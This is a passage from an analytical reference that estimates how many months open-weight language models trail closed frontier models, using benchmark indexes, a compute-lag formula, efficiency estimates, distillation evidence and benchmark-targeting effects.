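Nearly all the lags for individual models above are measured backward from the open-weight model. A lag measured forward from a closed model, such as the 16 months that Llama 3.1 405B took to match GPT-4, can be very different for the same open-weight model.

In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to score above GPT-5. It came out on 20 April 2026, 8.4 months after GPT-5, and that gap is GPT-5's forward-looking lag. But K2.6 scored 151.6, and the first closed model to score that high was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so K2.6's backward-looking lag was only five months.

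A backward-looking lag measures how old the abilities of today's open-weight models are. To estimate when an open-weight model will match a newly released closed model, an analyst needs forward-looking lags. A closed model's forward-looking lag is unknown until an open-weight model matches it, so recent closed models without a match are left out unless the analyst counts the time since their release as a minimum lag.

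Past lags are also a weak basis for predicting an exact date. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* discussed a backward-looking lag on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on another of the company's indexes.

### How other indexes compare

That figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis because the company changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

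Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when its lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. On that day K3.1 Pro's score was 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A lag at release is therefore shorter than the average lag over the following weeks, which is partly why Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four-month average differ. The choice of release date can also change the lag. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that people could use the model through Moonshot's interface from 23 October. Counting from then would reduce the lag to 52 days, but nobody could download the model yet.

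Three of the models in Raschka's analysis also have ECI scores, so their lags at release can be compared directly:

| Model | Weights released | Lag on the ECI, strict rule | Lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 33 days | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 34 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 143 days | 95 days |

The lag grew from about one month to almost five on the ECI, but rose and then fell on the Progress Index. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the choice of index can affect whether open-weight models seem to be catching up.

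Small differences in ranking explain much of the disagreement. Counting back 130 days from DeepSeek-R1's release gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 scored above both, so its match is the later o1. Kimi K3's ECI match is GPT-5.4 Pro, an expensive version of GPT-5.4. Without that model, the match would be GPT-5.5 and K3's ECI lag would fall to 94 days, almost the same as Raschka's result.

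Even indexes from the same company can lead to different matches. Raschka matched K3.1 Pro to Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On that index the match would be Opus 5.5.

Some indexes cover a single field. Jaeho Lee and Barry used one of these, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, to estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

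The estimated lag of open-weight models is six to seven months in hacking and four months in general, but the difference may come from the method rather than a particular weakness at hacking, because the general average is six months under the strict rule. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest a similar lag in both areas. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Its general lag on the ECI was 6.9 months.

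AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its tests show the lag in hacking has shortened. Epoch AI's general averages do not show the same decline.

### Unreleased closed models

All these measures leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI requires enough public benchmark results to calculate an ECI, and notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka says that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that the true lag may also be longer because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

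OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, according to Epoch AI's table, almost four months before releasing it. Counting from the announcement would raise the upper end of K2.5's lag from 9.4 to 13.2 months, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

Counting an unreleased model lengthens a lag only if that model was the first to reach the score being compared. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, is not among the frontier models in Epoch AI's September data. Including it would not change Kimi K3's lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in March, but could lengthen the lag of later open-weight models with higher scores.

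Missing open-weight models have the opposite effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, so it said the current gap probably looked larger than it was. More testing can fix that, but outsiders cannot test a closed model that its developer keeps private.

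## Putting both estimates on one scale

Kimi K2.5 has a compute lag of three to four years and a score lag of six to nine months. Part of that difference would exist even if open-weight developers had no special advantage, because AI developers in general need less compute each year to reach the same score. A simple formula can estimate the size of that part.

The formula is this reference's simplification, but its main assumption comes from Ho and colleagues. They assume capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute if a developer keeps its methods and data the same. Better methods or data shift the whole line upwards.

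### The formula

On this assumption, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Older test results from Epoch AI roughly fit this pattern. Above 1e24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, so researchers often multiply compute by efficiency and call the result effective compute.

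Orders of magnitude turn this multiplication into addition. A factor of ten is 1, a factor of three is about 0.48 and a factor of two is about 0.30. The formula uses five quantities, all in these units:

- R is the compute gap between the closed frontier and the open-weight model on a given date.
- g is the yearly growth of the closed frontier's training compute.
- h is the yearly gain in training efficiency that all developers share.
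- d is the open-weight developers' efficiency advantage over closed developers on that date.
- b is the effect of benchmark targeting on the open-weight model's score, expressed as the extra compute that would have raised the score equally.

Going back one year lowers the closed frontier's compute by g. Closed models therefore used as much compute as the open-weight model R/g years ago:

compute lag = R ÷ g

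Going back one year lowers the closed frontier's capability by g + h, because closed developers had less compute and also less efficient methods. The open-weight model is behind by R in compute, but d and b make up some of that gap in its score:

score lag = (R − d − b) ÷ (g + h)

Both results are in years. Even if d and b are zero, the score lag is shorter than the compute lag whenever h is positive. In that case, the score lag equals the compute lag multiplied by g ÷ (g + h), however large the compute gap is.

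### A worked example

Suppose an open-weight model has a tenth of the closed frontier's compute, so R = 1. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year (g = 0.70) and training efficiency improves threefold (h = 0.48). The values of d and b below are illustrations:

| Open-weight advantage | Compute lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0, b = 0) | 17 months | 10 months |
| Three times the efficiency (d = 0.48, b = 0) | 17 months | 5 months |
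| The same, plus benchmark targeting (d = 0.48, b = 0.2) | 17 months | 3 months |

In the first row, the new open-weight model used the same amount of compute as closed developers used 17 months ago. Methods have become almost five times as efficient since then, so the new model is much better than the closed model of that time. It matches a closed model from 10 months ago, which used about 2.5 times as much compute but had methods 2.5 times less efficient.

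Progress that everyone shares therefore accounts for seven months of the difference between the two lags. Each additional 0.1 of d or b shortens the score lag by about one month and doesn't change the compute lag. If d and b added up to 1, the score lag would be zero, even though the model would still have a tenth of the frontier's compute.

### Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

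That estimate now looks less certain. Anson Ho, its lead author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The analysis also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

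Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues measured how capability rose with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, where models in the same family share methods and data. They then calculated how much of the frontier's progress could not be explained by compute. Their central estimate was a sixfold efficiency gain per year, but the individual families gave fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold gains. In 2026, after reviewing the literature, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold per year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

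Aaron Scher obtained still higher figures in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). For each of several score levels, Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it. This fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold, although individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One critic suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed them, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

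Scher's figures measure how quickly later developers catch up, which is different from h. Later developers can learn from a stronger model's outputs, and their models may be better prepared for the tests. In the formula, those effects belong mainly to d and b. In the second row of the worked example, the open-weight model matches a closed model from five months earlier with about a fifth of its compute. That equals a 37-fold gain per year, although the shared rate is only threefold. Using a catch-up rate for h and then adding a separate d would count the same advantage twice.

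*The Price of Progress* (2025) also reports a gain of about three times a year, but this does not support the 2024 estimate. The 2025 figure is based on the falling price of running open models, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

### How much of the gain depends on scale or data

The formula assumes that efficiency gains are the same for large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenge this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without various improvements, then extrapolated the gains to the compute levels of 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold per year, while the 2024 study had found a gain of about 22,000-fold.

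Two changes produced 88% of their total, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was a better balance between parameters and training data. Both help more as compute grows. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times less at a higher level.

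This affects the formula in two ways. First, the measured rate depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design gain about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. Score lags in 2026 compare Transformers with other Transformers, so some of the progress measured since 2012 doesn't apply to those lags.

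Second, developers with less compute may gain less from the same discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 1e18 FLOP. If recent improvements depend on scale in the same way, open-weight developers with smaller training runs would start with a disadvantage, which would appear in the formula as a negative d.

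The evidence for this is strongest for old changes and small models. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the study does not cover innovations after 2023. Anson Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data is an easier explanation for that than methods that need larger training runs.

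Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from data. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together improved efficiency about 1.57-fold per year. Patel and Han expect their small runs to miss gains that appear only at larger scales, but they also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

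*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a similarly low figure for methods alone. It estimates that post-Transformer improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, and attributes much of the remaining progress to data.

How a gain affects the score lag depends on whether all developers can use it, regardless of whether it comes from data or algorithms. Public datasets can raise h for everyone, but data that one company buys from human experts may improve only that company's models.

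### How the score lag changes with h

The table applies these estimates to the worked example, keeping R = 1 and g = 0.70. The compute lag is 17 months in every row.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Score lag, d = 0 and b = 0 | Score lag, d = 0.48 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 13 months | 7 months |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 12 months | 6 months |
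| 3 times | Epoch AI, 2024 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 20 times | Scher's overall guess | 6 months | 3 months |

The score lag is less uncertain than h because h is added to g and both are on a logarithmic scale. When d and b are zero, Anson Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives a score lag of 12 months at the low end of the interval and 5 months at the high end.

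At 20 times a year, the score lag is six months even with no open-weight advantage. That equals Epoch AI's average for early 2026 under the strict matching rule. A short score lag is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers are more efficient or target benchmarks, unless the analyst has good estimates of R and h.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes steady progress, but reasoning training produced a sudden jump. According to research cited in Anson Ho's review, it raised early reasoning models' scores on tests such as GPQA roughly as much as ten times more training compute would have. R also leaves out the extra compute these models use while answering.

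After such a jump, the score lag may mostly measure how quickly open-weight developers copied the new method. Suppose a new method suddenly gives closed models a gain of one order of magnitude, and an open-weight developer adopts it four months later. Steady progress adds another 0.39 orders of magnitude over those four months. If the open-weight model's remaining gap is between 0.39 and 1.39, it scores above the last closed model without the method but below the first one with it. The first closed model with the method is therefore the earliest to score at least as well, and the score lag is four months. For a gap of 1, the formula would have given 10 months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

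The jump may also explain why recent estimates of h are higher than the 2024 one. Converted to the ECI scale, Ho and colleagues' average result implies about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, which is equivalent to 2.6 orders of magnitude of compute, but it used only about three times as much, or 0.5 orders of magnitude. The remaining 2.1 orders of magnitude imply an efficiency gain of 7 to 8 times a year. If reasoning training accounted for one of those orders of magnitude, the remaining gain is about three times a year. This calculation is rough because GPT-5's compute is uncertain and the separate Llama families imply gains from 5 to 20 times a year before removing the jump.

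A single value of h, d or b also cannot describe every kind of capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. An analyst estimating the lag in programming would need values for programming, whereas Patel and Han's rate, for example, comes from ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

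Compute growth has been uneven too. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. With that value for g, the worked example's score lag would be 17 months instead of 10. The two lags also cover different periods, so the average growth over the past three years may suit the compute lag but not the score lag.

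The choice of closed model matters even more for Kimi K2.5. Measured against Grok 4, the largest known closed model when K2.5 came out, R is 1.94. With threefold efficiency growth and no open-weight advantage, the formula gives a score lag of 20 months. By the trend line, K2.5's actual score lag was about seven months, so d and b would have to total about 1.2, equivalent to 17 times more compute. But Grok 4 was much less efficient than GPT-5, so much of that apparent open-weight advantage is a difference in efficiency between two closed developers.

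## Efficiency differences between open-weight and closed developers

Kimi K2.5's efficiency advantage is much smaller when measured against GPT-5 instead of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as much training compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for K2.5. GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, the higher score accounts for a factor of 1.6 of that difference, which would make K2.5 about seven times as efficient. But K2.5 came out almost six months later. If methods improve threefold a year, every developer became about 1.7 times as efficient in that time, which leaves K2.5 with an advantage of about 4.3 times. If they improve tenfold a year, the advantage is 2.4 times.

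By the same calculation, K2.5 was almost 60 times as efficient as Grok 4. OpenAI was therefore more than ten times as efficient as xAI, a bigger gap than between Moonshot and OpenAI.

Even the fourfold figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "Speculative". If OpenAI used a quarter as much compute as estimated, the advantage disappears. Some of the apparent advantage may also come from benchmark targeting in K2.5. Still, a severalfold advantage is plausible enough to need an explanation.

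### Inventing and copying methods

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the frontier's methods, or training on the outputs of frontier models. This group currently includes many open-weight and Chinese developers.

By Ho's test, each route matters only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. In the formula, an equal gain raises h, but only an unequal gain raises d.

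A shortage of compute may encourage invention. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model keeps in memory as it processes text, and GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning. A developer also risks less money on an unusual design when the training run is small.

But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a larger budget lets them test more ideas. Some discoveries also save more compute at larger scales. Closed developers can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho credits Google and OpenAI with modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that developers with more compute probably have an advantage in invention.

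Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it and can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with about half the training compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Aaron Scher points out in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* that knowing something is possible also helps. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead and others work out how it did it. It found that in each new era, open models took half as long to catch up as in the previous one.

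However, catching up faster does not necessarily mean using less compute. A developer that copies a method still has to train a new model with it, which might take three months while frontier models continue to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need for research.

Closed developers can copy too, especially from competitors that publish their weights and technical reports. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models. Ho doubts that copying helps smaller developers enough to offset a tenfold compute gap.

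### Training on the outputs of stronger models

Ho finds a clearer advantage for smaller developers in training on frontier models' outputs. A developer that is behind can learn from a rival's stronger model, while the leader can learn only from its own.

Developers usually call this distillation. In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Closed models' interfaces do not provide enough information for that, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so outsiders train on the teacher's written answers instead.

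DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI lists these scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
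| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about 4% as many active parameters as R1. It reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%, its score showed little evidence of learning.

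Ho compares the students with models that reached the same scores without distillation. Those models used several times as much pretraining compute as the students on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. A likely reason for the difference is that a small model can learn the techniques needed for MATH from worked examples, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall, which fits this explanation. Scores on MATH were also close to the maximum, and the three larger students are within 2 points of each other there but up to 13 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

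The gain from distillation also depends on the student model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, rose from under 1% to 52–55%, compared with only 3% after training on questions and answers without a frontier model's reasoning. On MATH, training on the frontier models' solutions raised the score to 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. The large saving on MATH in DeepSeek's experiment therefore cannot be assumed to apply to distillation in general.

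For a broader measure, Ho uses Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

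Fewer tokens or parameters do not translate directly into less compute, and Ho calls the evidence weak. Ho guesses that distillation can give broad, near-frontier capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. K2.5's estimated advantage over GPT-5 is in that range, although distillation need not be the cause.

### How much open-weight developers depend on distillation

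Companies rarely disclose how much of their training data comes from rivals' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a US policy organisation. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts.

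Moonshot's share was 3.4 million exchanges, or 34 to 85 billion tokens at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Even if Moonshot used all these tokens for K2.5, they would make up less than 0.3% of the model's training data. Such a small fraction can still matter, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1. But the number of tokens doesn't reliably predict their effect. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have produced almost as many tokens as the R1 dataset contained, and Lambert expected them to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model.

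US officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot resolve this disagreement. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say distillation has plausibly had a significant influence. They also list smuggled chips among the American contributions to Chinese models, but extra chips increase a developer's compute without improving its efficiency.

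Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thinks the importance of distillation has been oversold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's answers mainly give the student model a start on difficult problems, and that the large improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, which a rival's model cannot supply. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without any starting examples, and it still learned to reason, though less efficiently.

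Lambert similarly argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation contributed a larger share of a model's performance before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Experiments at Apple support that last point. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which grew with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. These students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities during pretraining, so the thresholds may not apply to models trained on a teacher's written answers.

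Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving is therefore more convincing as an upper limit on what distillation can do than as a measure of what it did for a particular open-weight model. Distillation could have contributed much less to K2.5.

### Sparse models and reasoning training

Model design can also lower the compute needed to reach a given score. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse, meaning each token uses only some of their parameters, while dense models use all their parameters for every token.

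Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on almost the same number of tokens. Llama is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion. Llama therefore needed about 13 times as much training compute as K2.

Chips perform fewer operations when they train a sparse model, so this part of the reduction in compute is real. However, FLOP counts leave out the memory needed to hold all the parameters and the data that chips exchange when tokens move between experts.

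A sparse model also tends to be weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so dividing 1 trillion by 32 billion would greatly overstate the gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a twofold advantage for modern mixture-of-experts designs over ordinary Transformers, which is more realistic, although their experiments used small models.

Closed developers probably build sparse models too. If GPT-4 had used all of the 1.8 trillion parameters attributed to it for every token, its estimated training compute would have been enough for only about 1.9 trillion tokens. That is an eighth of what Moonshot used for K2, which seems too little for such a large model. Sparse design would give open-weight developers an advantage only if they used it more effectively than closed developers do.

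Reasoning training lets a developer get much higher scores from a modest base model. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3e24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates R1's total at about 4e24 FLOP. DeepSeek therefore used roughly a fifth more compute to add the kind of training that raised scores on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

The saving applies only to training. A reasoning model generates many more tokens before it answers, so part of the cost moves to whoever runs it. A commenter on Scher's post objected that this makes training compute a worse measure of what a capability costs.

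Sparse design and reasoning training help explain how K2.5 could score 22 ECI points above the first GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute. They are a weaker explanation for an advantage over GPT-5, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models and made GPT-5 by putting more reasoning training into a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

### Compute missing from the count

An open-weight developer can also seem more efficient than it is because the usual compute count covers little beyond the main training run. After that run, Moonshot trained K2.5 on example answers and then used reinforcement learning for coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, according to an Interconnects summary. Z.ai put GLM-5 through three successive stages of reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's own attempts.

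Synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, can also take a lot of compute to produce. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the project used millions of GPU hours to produce it. Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in tokens does not account for that compute.

These omissions distort a comparison only if they are larger for one side:

apparent advantage = true advantage × (1 + u_open) ÷ (1 + u_closed)

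Here, u is the ratio of uncounted to counted compute. Suppose the estimate for GPT-5 is complete, but the estimate for K2.5 omits reinforcement learning and synthetic data, for which Moonshot used another 50% of the counted compute (u_open = 0.5). K2.5's apparent advantage of 4.3 times would then shrink to about 2.9 times. If OpenAI's u were also 0.5, the true advantage would be 4.3 times. If OpenAI's u were larger than Moonshot's, K2.5's true advantage would be larger than the apparent one.

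A teacher's compute can change the result much more. Developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, used their 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher for several smaller ones. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) compares their compute with that of similar-sized models. One of the students has 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a comparable model, took 5.6e22 FLOP by the same method of counting:

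| Compute included for the Apertus student | Total (FLOP) | Compared with SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 0.8e22 | 7 times less |
| The above, plus generating the teacher's outputs | 2.2e22 | 2.5 times less |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 39e22 | 7 times more |

The paper describes the students' performance as competitive, so the ratios are only a rough guide to efficiency. The middle row also counts all the compute for the outputs toward one student, although the whole family shared them. If that compute were divided equally among three students, the saving would be about 4.4 times.

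Few developers publish this much detail. Katherine Lambert and Sasha Luccioni (2026) point out in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* that claims about distillation's efficiency rarely include the work involving the teacher model.

Generating the teacher's outputs would add very little to K2.5's training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that the teacher's side accounts for most of the compute used in distillation, but that estimate assumes a large teacher and a student that trains mainly on its outputs. A teacher with 1 trillion active parameters would need about 1.7e23 FLOP to produce 85 billion tokens, only 3% of K2.5's training compute. Counting the compute that Anthropic used to train Claude would add far more.

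Whether to include a teacher model's training compute depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how much compute a developer needs today should leave it out, because the teacher already exists. Someone asking whether open-weight developers could have reached the same capability without closed models should include it, at least in part.

The same rule must also apply to closed models. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A commenter on Scher's post suggested that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first training GPT-4.5, and estimated that GPT-4.5 took about 2e26 FLOP. If that is right, including GPT-4.5 would roughly quadruple GPT-5's total training compute and make K2.5 look relatively more efficient.

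Some of the alternatives to distillation also use almost no compute. Millidge says that Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but Millidge thinks they prefer to distill because it is much cheaper. Part of the saving from distillation is therefore the cost of human labour, which a FLOP count does not include for either side.

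### Reasons to expect closed developers to be more efficient

Closed developers have much more compute for research. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Closed developers can also study open-weight models in detail, while their own methods are harder for outsiders to see. And they can keep their strongest models private and use them to train other models. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model for a time, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

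The largest training runs, such as Grok 4's, can make closed developers look less efficient than they are. Open-weight developers have had inefficient runs too, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much compute as the comparable DeepSeek-V3. One of Scher's critics proposed measuring how quickly developers catch up with Grok and Llama separately from how quickly they catch up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

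An analyst using the formula therefore has to take R and d from the same closed model. Combining K2.5's compute gap to Grok 4 with its fourfold advantage over GPT-5 would predict a score lag of about 13 months, but the actual lag was about seven.

If closed developers are at least as efficient and also use far more compute, their lead should be growing. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert finds it surprising that the lead had not grown since the second half of 2025. One explanation is that the best closed models had a smaller compute lead than the largest training runs suggest, as GPT-5 did. Lambert also believes that closed models are generally more robust and useful than open models with similar benchmark scores. If so, some of open-weight developers' apparent efficiency exists only on benchmarks.

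## Training towards public benchmarks

An open-weight model can match a closed model on benchmarks without being as capable in general if its developer trained it towards those benchmarks. The simplest way this happens is that test questions end up in the training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, including public benchmarks and their answers, and their filters don't remove all of the test material. A model that would normally solve 60% of a test scores 64% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions.

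Developers can also build training environments that resemble a benchmark. For example, a developer can prepare a model for a bug-fixing benchmark by collecting thousands of other bugs with automatic checks and using them for reinforcement learning. The model gains a real skill, but it may improve much more at short, checkable repairs than at programming in general. This can happen even when the developer isn't targeting the benchmark, because tasks with checkable answers are convenient for both training and testing.

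Choosing among versions of a model by their test scores partly selects for luck. Suppose ten versions are equally capable, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer will publish the highest score, which will be about 3 points above the average of the ten.

Any of these makes the open-weight model match the scores of a newer closed model, which shortens its score lag. On a test with an ECI slope of 0.08, a rise from 60% to 64% looks like a gain of about 2 points in capability. If the same happened on every test, the score lag would shrink by almost two months at the current pace of the frontier. The compute lag would barely change, because ten thousand test questions of 1,000 tokens each would add only 10 million tokens to the 30.5 trillion that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 and K2.5, and compute counts mostly leave out reinforcement learning.

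### Lags on public and private tests

If developers of open-weight models target public benchmarks more than closed developers do, their models should be further behind on tests whose questions the developers cannot see. In *How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Ihle and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference. The study is separate from Epoch AI's 2024 report of the same name. Håvard Tveit Ihle runs WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

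The study uses 17 benchmarks:

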